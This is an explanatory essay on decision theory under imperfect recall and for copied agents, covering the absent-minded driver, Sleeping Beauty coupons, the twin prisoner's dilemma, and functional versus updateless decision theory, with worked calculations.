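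The agent manages this by remembering which plan it is following. It can infer that chance moved left if it has switched plans, and right if it hasn't. But the information set was supposed to represent an agent that no longer knows which way chance moved. In Halpern and Moses's account of the argument, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, the situations an agent cannot distinguish may differ from the points in one information set. *From rules to runs* (2015) draws a similar distinction between the rules of a game and what a player knows in an actual run of play.

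The tree doesn't specify whether the agent chooses a policy at the start or only when it acts, whether it can change the policy along the way, or whether it remembers having changed it. Piccione and Rubinstein list such questions in their reply, and also ask whether the agent can decide when to decide and whether it can randomise. They say none of this affects the analysis of optimal behaviour when the agent has perfect recall. They also suggest a battlefield story for the same tree. An officer in the field sees the enemy but can't describe the position to the artillery officer, though he may still be able to send an order to fire. The pair can get 3.5 if his order can depend on what he saw, but only 3 if all instructions date from before the battle.

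Forgetting the plan altogether can be worse when more than one policy is best. Halpern and Pass note that an agent with a unique best policy can work it out again at every information set, so forgetting it does no harm. They then change the payoffs after a move to the right to −6 for calling left and 3 for calling right, which makes the two sides mirror images. Now there are two best policies, each worth 2.5, and they require opposite calls. An agent that goes on but can't remember which policy it chose can't tell what to call. It might prudently stop on both sides, for a payoff of 2. Copies in separate rooms can have the same trouble, because they can't ask each other which of two equally good policies they are following. A mechanical rule for copies therefore needs a fixed way of breaking ties.

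Halpern's remedy was to let the tree describe only the moves and payoffs, and to represent the agent's information separately. In the version Halpern and Moses describe, the agent has a local state containing everything it knows, which may include its current policy and any it has abandoned. Its instructions assign actions to local states. A local state that omits past changes of plan can match the information set. If the state includes those changes, the agent in the match-nature game gets its 3.5 legitimately.

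Piccione and Rubinstein credited Halpern's paper as the only one in its symposium that tried to enrich the model in this direction. They were less impressed by his other proposal, that an agent reconsidering its plan at an information set assume it is there for the first time. This removes the driver's conflict, because a driver who is sure he is at the first junction has no reason to depart from his plan of continuing two thirds of the time. But they saw no reason why a driver who confirms his plan should rule out the second junction. If wishes to change the plan always arise at the first opportunity, they could see why someone might take such a wish as evidence of a first visit, but then having no such wish should also give the driver evidence about where he is.

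Some of these questions are easy to answer for copies created at the same moment. No copy carries memories from another, and if reasoning leads one copy to abandon a policy, it leads every copy with the same evidence to do the same. But a modeller has to state these facts about the copies alongside the tree.

### Whose utility goes on a leaf

A folded tree has one utility on each leaf, which works when all the copies want the same thing. But even identical copies may want different things. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries, so their preferences conflict even though they are worded identically.

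He tests this on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Each time Beauty wakes, which is once on heads and twice on tails, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. She must decide the most she would pay for it. Since she can't tell her wakings apart, she buys every time or never. If she buys at a price of *x*, she loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails.

If the leaves carry the sum of the copies' gains, buying is worth

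½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

and she should buy at any price below 2/3. If they carry the average, it is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

and she should buy only below 1/2. The first price is what one would expect from a thirder and the second from a halfer, but neither calculation assigns a probability to being at any particular waking. Both start from the fair coin and differ only in the number on the tails leaf.

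We still have to specify whom the average includes. Suppose Beauty averages over her copies and *n* other people whose money the coupon doesn't affect. Buying then changes the average by −*x*/(1 + *n*) on heads and 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *n*) on tails, so she breaks even at *x* = 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*). This is 1/2 when *n* = 0, 4/7 when *n* = 1, and close to 2/3 when *n* is large. Armstrong compares this to a known difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities can depend on which observers they count as relevantly like themselves.

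Assigning utilities to the leaves is harder for selfish copies because "my gain" refers to someone different at each choice point. Armstrong handles this by naming the two possible copies Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal probability, and on tails both do. Beauty's selfishness can mean two things. If it follows physical continuity, she cares only about the copy called Beauty, and a world that contains only Snow White is worth 0 to her. If it follows psychological continuity, she cares about whichever copy exists on heads, since that person is just like her, but on tails she cares only about herself.

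| World | Probability | Sum | Average | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The psychologically selfish column is the same as the average column, so Beauty pays up to 1/2. For the physically selfish Beauty, buying is worth ½ − 3*x*/4, which is half its value under the sum and reaches zero at the same price of 2/3. The factor of a half matters only to an agent with mixed motives. Adding the psychologically selfish utility to the sum gives a break-even price of 3/5, while adding it to the physically selfish utility gives 4/7.

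The results for selfish copies also rest on a more contentious argument. When the copies share a goal, Armstrong can appeal to the original Beauty, who would want, before she goes to sleep, to commit her later selves to the best policy. Selfish copies don't share her goal or one another's, so he assumes instead that two problems deserve the same decision if they offer the same possible joint choices with the same utilities for each agent. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object that joint choices already exclude the case in which one copy buys and the other doesn't. He suggests in defence that all selfish agents would gain from a general agreement to reason this way.

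In the green rooms, summing and averaging lead to the same choice, because there are twenty copies however the coin lands. The average result of an accepted deal is +$0.60 on heads and −$2.60 on tails, so its expected value before the toss is −$1 per copy. For selfish copies, the best policy depends on whose winnings the leaves show. If they show the winnings of one particular copy, picked before the toss, that copy has a 90% chance of being in a green room on heads and a 10% chance on tails. The deal's expected value to that copy is again −$1, so the best policy is to refuse. If the leaves instead show the winnings of whoever is answering the question, both leaves where everyone says yes show +$1, so the best policy is to accept. The coin, the rooms and the information set are the same in both trees, so no method of solving them can determine which answer is right until it is specified whose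 winnings count.

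## Deciding which choices are linked

Even a tree with a utility on every leaf doesn't determine a single answer until someone has settled which of its choices are linked. Two decisions are linked if anyone evaluating one has to vary the other with it. In the green rooms example, the link came from the story. But people who accept the same story can disagree about whether it implies a link, as they often do over the prisoner's dilemma between twins.

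Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, open with a case of this kind. Two twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they decide in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each wants as much as possible for herself. With small numbers, one twin's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
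| Defect | 5 | 2 |

A twin gains 2 by defecting if she holds the other twin's choice fixed, and 1 by cooperating if she expects their choices to match. The payoffs and the twins' evidence are the same in both calculations.

### Putting both choices in one information set

In a folded tree, the twins' choice points share one information set. If *p* is the probability of cooperating, either twin can expect

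3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p*

and the best policy is always to cooperate. Once the modeller has drawn the information set, nothing remains to be judged.

Drawing a single information set around both twins is the contentious part, because it assumes both that they have the same evidence and that they count as one decider. Anyone can check the first assumption against the story, but the second doesn't follow from it. Two strangers in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma may also have exactly the same evidence, yet a game theorist gives each her own information set because they are two players. A causal decision theorist would agree that the twins have the same evidence and still draw two players, and nothing in the tree could show that this was a mistake.

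### Beliefs about a link that come true

Armstrong tried to extend his theory to agents who are not identical, and so could not take the link for granted. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, whenever both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. The twins could hold several such beliefs:

| What both twins believe | What each twin compares | What they do | Does the belief come true? |
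| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We will decide alike | 3 for cooperating, 2 for defecting | Both cooperate | Yes |
| We will decide oppositely | 0 for cooperating, 5 for defecting | Both defect | No |
| The other decides independently of me | Defecting gains 2 either way | Both defect | Yes |

So more than one linking can be self-confirming in the same problem, as Armstrong acknowledges. He treats causal decision theory as the acceptance of a linking like the one in the last row. An agent who follows his anthropic decision theory implements a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each world. The twins can easily choose between their two self-confirming linkings, because one gives each of them 3 and the other gives each of them 2. In other problems, different agents may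 do best under different linkings and would then have to negotiate. Armstrong sets that problem aside by assuming one agreed way of dividing the gains.

The definition also admits beliefs that are hardly about a link. For example, "Both of us will defect" restricts the joint decisions and comes true if both twins accept it. Checking whether a belief is self-confirming is therefore useful for ruling out proposed links, but it isn't enough to identify one.

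In Armstrong's example with non-identical agents, the assumption that copies will decide alike can fail. The coupon again pays £1 on tails, and copies with a shared cause should buy it at any price below £2/3, but each copy now has an independent 50% chance of valuing it at 5p more than its face value. If the copies believe that they will decide alike, buying at 68p loses their cause 2p on average. A copy without the extra valuation therefore refuses, while a copy with it buys because the extra value outweighs the loss. The belief is then false whenever only one copy has the extra valuation. If the copies instead treat their decisions as independent, both refuse, so they act alike because neither assumed that they would.

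Sharing a decision theory isn't enough to link two agents' decisions either. In another of Armstrong's examples, philosophers bet on whether the universe contains very many people like them. An altruist and an egoist who both follow his theory would bet differently even if they believed their bets matched, so their decisions are not linked.

To use this criterion, a modeller has to list the candidate linkings, state which agents would accept them, and supply a way of choosing when several pass. The modeller can test each linking mechanically by assuming it, working out what each agent would do, and comparing the result with the assumption.

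### One function, computed twice

Yudkowsky and Soares link the twins' choices through the function that both twins compute. An agent following functional decision theory treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and compares what would happen under each possible output. If two physical systems compute the same function, they say, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of seeing it on the other, although neither calculator affects the other. Likewise, both twins cooperate and get 3 if their function returns "cooperate", and both defect and get 2 if it returns "defect".

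This criterion links fewer things than evidential decision theory does. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the usual account, an evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the lesion doesn't compute or model the agent's decision, so their agent holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes.

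*Notes on "Can you control the past"* holds that if an algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really you. On this view, it can seem odd that a twin should treat a distant person's act as something she settles because we use "you" for a single physical instance.

As a formula, in the simplified version given by Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, the expected utility of an act *a* is

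Σ P(*o* | do(*F* = *a*)) × *U*(*o*)

The sum runs over outcomes *o*, and *F* is the output of the agent's function. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which represent variables as nodes and dependence as arrows. It means setting *F* to *a* by hand and changing only the variables downstream of *F*. Given a graph with arrows from *F* to both twins' acts, calculating the sum takes only arithmetic.

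The modeller must supply those arrows, and nobody has a general method for finding them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) says it is plausible that graphs could capture such problems, but not yet obvious how. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli still knew of no way, even in principle, to learn from observation and experiment what would happen if a function had a different output. The modeller also has to decide what counts as part of the function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes agents as instances of a decision algorithm combined with particular beliefs and utilities, so two people who reason the same way but have different goals may not be instances of the same function.

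### A policy node above both twins

Barnett wanted the twins to cooperate without appealing to mathematical functions that might have had other outputs. In policy-based causal decision theory, the graph contains only physical events, and one of its nodes is the agent's policy. The agent evaluates an act by setting that node to "be the kind of agent who takes this act here" and following the causal consequences. Anything downstream of the policy node, including copies and predictions, changes with it.

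The twins' choices are then linked only if the node lies upstream of both. Barnett puts it at the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Choosing the earliest such system places the node before the copies separated. Requiring the system to implement the procedure rules out the initial state of a deterministic universe, which fixes the agent's policy but doesn't implement it.

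Two stories show that whether agents' choices are linked depends on how the agents came to run the same algorithm. In one, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the earliest implementation and lies upstream of both agents, so setting it to "cooperate" gives each agent 3 and setting it to "defect" gives each 2. In the other story, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory," and the students independently choose the same algorithm. The policy node is now one student's design, and the other student's agent isn't downstream of it. If the other agent cooperates with probability *q*, the first student's agent gets an expected 3*q* from cooperating and 3*q* + 2 from defecting, so it should defect.

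The agents should cooperate in both stories under the same-function criterion, because they run the same algorithm in each. Barnett thinks that describing the twins as "logical copies" is incomplete until someone explains how they came to match. A defender of the criterion could reply that the explanation is irrelevant to someone who already knows for certain that they match.

MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar distinction with a different kind of graph. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has a second node above it, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Their twins have identical source code, which compiles into the same rule for both, and there are two ways to draw this:

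```
      PHYSICAL READING                 LOGICAL READING

        source code
         /       \
        v         v
    my rule   twin's rule          my rule -----> twin's rule
       |          |                   |                |
       v          v                   v                v
    my act    twin's act           my act         twin's act
        \        /                      \            /
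         v      v                        v          v
          payoff                            payoff
```

On the physical reading, changing my rule changes only what the code compiled into on my machine. The twin's rule stays the same, so I should defect. On the logical reading, changing my rule changes how the code compiles everywhere, including the twin's rule, so I should cooperate. Choosing a rule instead of an act is therefore not enough for cooperation. MacDermott and colleagues classify a theory that picks the best rule on the physical reading as updateless causal decision theory, and the twins defect if they follow it.

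Barnett's theory also picks a policy in a purely physical graph, but its twins can cooperate because Barnett identifies the policy node with the original source code, the common cause at the top of the graph. MacDermott and colleagues intervene one step lower, on the compiled rule. For two programs compiled from one file, moving the intervention up one arrow, from the compiled rule to the source code, changes the answer from defect to cooperate. Barnett admits a similar difficulty in the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion helps determine whether someone smokes, one could count it as part of the policy, and the agent would then have a reason not to smoke. Barnett's intuition is that the lesion only influences the policy, but Barnett finds the question of where to draw that line worryingly arbitrary.

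For this criterion, the modeller supplies a causal history and the position of the policy node. The usual rules for causal graphs then determine which choices are linked.

### Twins who see different things

Suppose one room is red and the other blue. A fair coin decided which twin went where, and the colour affects nothing else. A decision rule now has to cover both colours. If the twins share a rule and don't randomise, there are four possibilities:

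| Shared rule | Payoff to the twin in red | Payoff to the twin in blue | Value to either twin before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate only in red | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate only in blue | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The twins can tell their situations apart, so their choices are in different information sets. If only choices in the same information set are linked, each twin treats the other's choice as fixed, and both defect. But the folded tree still recommends cooperation. Let *p* be the probability of cooperating in red and *r* the probability in blue. A single player who picks both before the toss expects 2 + (*p* + *r*)/2, which is highest when both are 1. The link in the folded tree comes from treating the twins as one player with one policy. A shared information set only ensures that the policy can't treat them differently.

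The paint makes no difference to Armstrong's criterion. The belief that the twins will decide alike, whatever their colours, is still self-confirming, because each twin who holds it compares 3 with 2 and cooperates. The belief that they decide independently also remains self-confirming.

The same-function criterion leaves open how a function's outputs for different observations are linked. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent selects what the function returns for her current observation, not the whole rule. A twin in the red room who considers defecting therefore supposes that the function returns "defect" for red, but she also needs to know what it then returns for blue. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*, asked more generally whether an agent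 who supposes a different output for one problem can hold fixed the output for another. If so, the twin in red gains 2 by defecting. Otherwise, Schwarz notes, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Selecting the whole rule avoids this question, but only if the twin also ignores her colour when she ranks the rules. A twin who has seen red and wants the best payoff for the twin in red would pick "cooperate only in blue", expecting a payoff of 5. The twin in blue, reasoning the same way, would pick "cooperate only in red". Each expects the other to cooperate, but both defect and get 2. MacDermott and colleagues point out more generally that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must choose a rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on what she has observed. They call this combination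 updatelessness.

Barnett's agent likewise ignores whatever she has observed since the policy node. But Barnett's basic version describes a policy only by what it does in the decision problem at hand, so "the kind of agent who defects in the red room" might do anything in the blue one. The modeller must therefore also say whether the two rooms pose one decision problem or two. The twins cooperate if the rooms pose one problem, but defect if they pose two and the policy for red has no bearing on what happens in blue.

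### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

Much of the argument over functional decision theory is about whether its recommendations are sensible, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, describes that argument as an impasse. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. This objection would matter even to someone who liked the theory's recommendations.

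MacAskill gives the example of an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that is identical, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator may work out the sum and then return its negative, in which case the two run different algorithms. Or people there may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the two run the same algorithm in different notation. He thinks that the physical processes don't settle which description is right. Whether a twin or a predictor runs the agent's algorithm would then depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so would the agent's decision.

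He adds that on almost all accounts of physical computation, many processes run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision procedure, supposing that the procedure gave a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

MacAskill thinks relaxing "the same algorithm" to "a similar one" doesn't help, because many predictors run nothing like the agent's algorithm. One might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. He also imagines a series of Newcomb problems in which some physical process, like the lesion, gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one.

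Schwarz questions the supposition itself. If the function in fact returns "cooperate", then "the function returns defect" is mathematically false, and he knows of no good model for reasoning from such a premise. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects, which could have been true. Barnett's policy node has values of this form.

A commenter who had seen a draft of MacAskill's critique defended functional decision theory, writing that it was partly vague by design because it was meant to cover several theories. The commenter thought that other decision theories face the same indeterminacy, and that updateless decision theory at least makes clear sense for trees with a single player. That last point is true, but it doesn't help with the twins, because the dispute is over whether they are a single player.

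Barnett addresses the worry about the economy by citing two accounts of when a physical system implements a computation. One requires the system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure. Neither account allows any system to implement every computation, so both limit accidental matches, though they don't guarantee that each system has only one correct description.

The foreign calculator may be a weaker objection than it seems. Under either description, anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays. That link is enough for a decision, provided that the modeller states what the twin physically does for each output of the agent's function. The agent compares 3 with 2 if the twin always does the same, and 0 with 5 if she always does the opposite. Describing the second case as a different algorithm, or as the same one with its labels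 swapped, doesn't change the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares don't require identical machinery, only that the predictor contain an accurate representation of the agent's function, and they hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. If dependence comes in degrees, it need not vanish at any one point in MacAskill's series, although the best act still has to change somewhere. For the predictor who goes by nationality, MacAskill reports a suggestion from Abram Demski, who commented on his draft, that a functional decision theorist could accept taking both boxes. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

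The objection also applies to Barnett's theory, because one can't find the earliest system that "faithfully implements" a procedure without knowing what counts as implementing it. Armstrong's linkings avoid the objection because they restrict what two agents do without referring to algorithms. For example, the owners of the two calculators could both accept "we will decide alike" without agreeing on what the minus sign means.

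## Choosing the policy with the highest value and computing it

Once someone has drawn the tree, put utilities on its leaves and folded the linked deciders into one player, the simplest complete procedure is to write the ex ante value as a function of the action probabilities and find the probabilities that maximize it. This rule, which cousin_it used for folded trees, needs no self-locating beliefs and no separate account of what each copy controls.

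### The value as a polynomial

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, the formula for the ex ante value amounts to

*U*(μ) = Σ *u*(*z*) × Π (probability of each move on the path to *z*)

where μ is the policy, the sum runs over the leaves *z*, and Π stands for a product. The probabilities of chance moves are fixed numbers and those of the agent's moves are unknowns, so *U* is a polynomial. Its degree is at most the largest number of choices on any one path.

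For the absent-minded driver, who drives on at a junction with probability *p*, the polynomial is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. It is highest at *p* = 2/3, where its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero and its value is 4/3. A driver with this policy takes the disastrous exit on a third of his trips, gets home on two ninths and sleeps at the motel on four ninths. Tewolde and colleagues describe a longer road with three junctions, where the first two exits are worth nothing, the third is worth 10 and driving past all three is worth 1. The value of a policy is then 10*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which reaches its maximum of about 1.83 at *p* = 20/27.

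The procedure needs no new idea when the driver has some evidence about where he is. Suppose there is a coloured light at each junction, as in a variant that Armstrong considered. It is green half the time at the first junction and two thirds of the time at the second, and otherwise red. The driver now has two information sets, so a policy consists of two numbers, the probability *r* of driving on at a red light and the probability *g* of driving on at a green one. He passes the first junction with probability (*r* + *g*)/2 and the second, if he reaches it, with probability (*r* + 2*g*)/3. The value is therefore

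*U* = (*r* + *g*)/2 × [4 − 3 × (*r* + 2*g*)/3] = (*r* + *g*)(4 − *r* − 2*g*)/2

If he always drives on at red (*r* = 1), the value becomes (3 + *g* − 2*g*²)/2, which is highest at *g* = 1/4. A larger *r* would still raise the value there, but *r* cannot exceed 1. The value has no peak inside the range and is lower on the other edges, so the best policy is *r* = 1 and *g* = 1/4.

| Drives on at red | Drives on at green | Passes first junction | Passes second junction, if reached | Value |
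| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Always | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Always | Never | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| Always | 1/4 of the time | 5/8 | 1/2 | 25/16 |

Red is more common at the first junction, where the driver wants to drive on, so he treats it as a signal to do so. The second row gives the policy of a driver who ignores the light. The light raises the driver's expected payoff from 4/3 to 25/16, a gain of about 0.23. It also partly replaces randomising, because a driver who can't randomise gets 3/2 with the light and 1 without it.

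### Two kinds of randomising

These calculations assume that the driver makes a new random choice at each junction. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Scott Garrabrant gave an example that shows how much this assumption matters. Someone copies you and puts both copies in identical situations. Each must choose A or B, and they win if their choices differ.

Under a mixed policy, a single random draw at the start selects a deterministic policy. Both copies then follow it in the same situation, so they make the same choice and never win. Under a behavioural policy, each copy randomises independently. If each picks A with probability *p*, they win with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is one half at *p* = 1/2. The driver can also do better with a behavioural policy, because a mixed policy can only select between always exiting and always driving on, and so never averages more than 1.

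Neither kind of randomising helps a single player unless some path passes through the same information set twice. The value of a mixed policy is a weighted average of the values of the policies it selects from, so the best of those is at least as good. For behavioural policies, if every path passes through each information set at most once, *U* is linear in the probabilities at any one set. The agent can then replace the random choice there with the best single action without lowering the value, and repeat this at the other sets to get a deterministic policy. This argument fails with absentmindedness because *U* then includes squares and higher powers of the probabilities.

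Another commenter, badger, related the distinction to a theorem by Harold Kuhn. Roughly, mixed and behavioural policies are equivalent if and only if a game has perfect recall. If recall is imperfect but there is no absentmindedness, a mixed policy can still reproduce any behavioural one, but some mixed policies have no behavioural equivalent, because a single random draw can coordinate choices at different information sets.

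Garrabrant thought it was an empirical question which kind of policy an agent can use, and he doubted that behavioural policies were realistic because they seem to require a non-deterministic agent. cousin_it replied that it seemed reasonable to let the driver toss a coin whenever he faced a choice. Garrabrant accepted this and suggested modelling the coin as a third action that leads to a chance point. A deterministic agent with free access to a fair coin can then do whatever a randomising agent does. The driver's expected value depends on how many tosses he gets at each junction. With one toss, he can drive on half the time, for an expected value of 5/4. With two, he can drive on unless both come up heads, which raises it to 21/16. To drive on with probability exactly 2/3, he can toss twice, start again if he gets two heads, and drive on after two of the other three results.

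Garrabrant also proposed labelling the information sets at which the agent can randomise, with randomising allowed by default. The problem's description needs some such label because the branches, utilities and information sets are the same whether the two copies each have their own coin or have none, but their best chance of winning is one half with the coins and zero without them.

### Comparing whole policies

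Different observations can help Garrabrant's copies more than coins can. In a coordination problem from Wei Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must output A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their outputs differ and nothing if they match, and both care about the total.

Wei Dai devised this problem as an apparent counterexample to his own theory. Under UDT1, the first version of updateless decision theory, an agent works out what would follow from each possible output for the input it has received, then returns the best output. Wei Dai had assumed that copies doing this would reach the best overall policy, because each considers its logical connection to the others. But a copy with input 1 can't work out what follows from returning A unless it knows what the other copy returns on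 input 2. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to return A or B, then A and B each have an expected value of $10. If both copies then break the tie alphabetically, they both return A and get nothing.

His repaired version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
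| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. The expected utility of a mapping *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world program, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent assigns to *E* on the supposition that it implements *f*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving input *X*, returns *f*\*(*X*). As McAllister notes, the first part of the calculation doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to repeat it.

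Two mappings tie for best here, so the copies again need a fixed way of breaking ties. Copies that run the same code can check the mappings in the same order and keep the first of the best ones. Wei Dai described his fix as straightforward when all the agents already have the same source code and preferences. He needed the condition about source code because agents running different code could break the tie differently.

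One reply was that UDT1 could already win, because its definition doesn't specify how an agent estimates what would follow from an output. One could build an agent that is certain, on input 1, that the other copy returns B, and certain, on input 2, that the other copy returns A. Each copy would then choose correctly, and both beliefs would be true. But a critic pointed out that whoever gave the agent those beliefs would have had to solve the coordination problem first. Under UDT1.1, the agent solves that problem itself.

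The change also helps when no policies are tied for best. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. The copies win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing otherwise, so obeying is the unique best policy. A version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove about all copies with its own input can't prove what obeying would be worth. When it is told to press button 1, the payoff also depends on what a copy does when told to press button 2. An agent that compares whole mappings can calculate the payoff of "always obey" directly.

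On a tree, inputs 1 and 2 are two information sets. If the agent returns A with probability *a* at the first and *b* at the second, the value is 20[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]. Maximising over *a* and *b* together gives the same two solutions as UDT1.1. This is why cousin_it could say his model handled such problems automatically.

### Keeping to the plan after learning more

The policy with the highest ex ante value is best from the root of the tree, but it is disputed whether an agent further down the tree has reason to follow it. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post by AlephNeil, illustrates the dispute with Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay on arrival. His utility is 0 if she leaves him there, 9 if he reaches town and pays, and 10 if he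 reaches town and doesn't. At the outset, a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0, but once he is in town, he does better by refusing.

AlephNeil notes that a probabilistic version of this problem has the same structure as the absent-minded driver's. If the prediction is a choice point in the same information set as the payment, and *p* is the probability of paying, the hitchhiker's value is *p*[10(1 − *p*) + 9*p*] = 10*p* − *p*². This is the driver's formula with 10 and 9 in place of 4 and 1. The value increases with *p* up to *p* = 1, so the hitchhiker should always pay. If paying left him with only 2, the value would be 10*p* − 8*p*², and he should pay with probability 5/8.

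The usual method of updating on what one observes and then choosing the best act often agrees with the plan. According to AlephNeil, a player who forgets nothing can use this method by working backwards from the end of the tree, if the tree contains only the player's moves and chance moves. The two can differ when the player forgets, or when something in the world responds to the player's policy instead of the player's act.

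The main argument for keeping to the plan in those cases is that no other way of behaving does better on average. If the tree lists everything the agent can respond to, updating and then reconsidering is one of the policies on the tree, so its ex ante value cannot exceed the maximum. For example, a hitchhiker who will reconsider in town has a policy of refusing to pay, which leaves him in the desert.

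AlephNeil adds a more philosophical argument. It assumes that there is no objective present moment and no persisting personal identity, that a person doesn't differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton, and that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel. Someone who accepts all this can treat a prediction of his choice as another occasion on which he chooses. The calculation needs none of these strong assumptions, but they bear on whether an agent who has learned which branch he is on should still care about the others.

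Schwarz objects to that last step. He considers an agent who can see a million dollars in the box on the right. If the agent follows functional decision theory, it still considers what the box would contain if the theory recommended something else. Schwarz says the theory treats the million's presence as irrelevant. Taking only that box means giving up $1,000 the agent can also see, because of a possibility that visibly didn't occur.

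The strength of this objection depends on how much the agent has learned. The absent-minded driver learns nothing at a junction, since he always knew he would reach one, so he can't claim that new information has made his plan obsolete. A copy in a green room has learned something about the coin, but the deal still affects a total that every copy cares about. The objection is strongest for the hitchhiker in town and for someone facing counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails, because they can no longer reach the part of the tree that justified the plan.

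Another difficulty is choosing which earlier point of view to evaluate policies from. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent's initial probability of heads was *h* instead of one half. A policy of paying is then worth 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive only if *h* is above 1/101, so an agent that started out nearly certain of tails should plan to refuse. A finished tree fixes the point of view because it has one root with fixed probabilities, but whoever drew the tree had to choose that root. An agent without a tree would also have to decide how much of its knowledge, including mathematical knowledge, to set aside.

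Some philosophers think updateless decision theory doesn't conflict with causal and evidential decision theory, because it is about which policy is best, while they are about which act is best given what the agent knows. On this view, the hitchhiker can consistently believe that paying is the better policy and refusing is the better act. MacAskill argues similarly in his critique of functional decision theory.

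Abram Demski rejects this truce. He argues that a set of beliefs and a list of available acts do not fully specify a decision problem. A full problem must also determine what happens when a given decision procedure is used, including which situations the procedure meets and how often. It is fair to judge a procedure by its results only if the beliefs it is given match what happens when it is used. Demski calls such a problem calibrated for that procedure. The smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for causal decision theory. Causal agents smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so in a population of them smoking would not indicate the lesion, contrary to the statistics in the problem. Demski would compare procedures by their average results in calibrated problems, and by that standard the procedure that follows the best policy does best.

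His second argument is about what makes something a single agent. An agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose, much as an animal's organs do, and good advice should not set them against each other. The hitchhiker in the desert would give up some utility to bind his later self to pay, while his later self would give up some to escape that commitment. Demski argues similarly in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in a sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another theory. His formal model distinguishes acts that modify the agent, such as a robot soldering its own circuits, from acts that look the same from outside but don't, such as a robot pretending to solder them.

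Demski concedes that updateless decision theory has drawbacks. It needs an initial probability distribution from which to evaluate policies, whereas rival theories need only the agent's current beliefs. He also describes a stricter kind of calibration that is more favorable to updating. This kind lets a predictor imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary, so an agent in counterfactual mugging would have to assign some probability to being inside the prediction.

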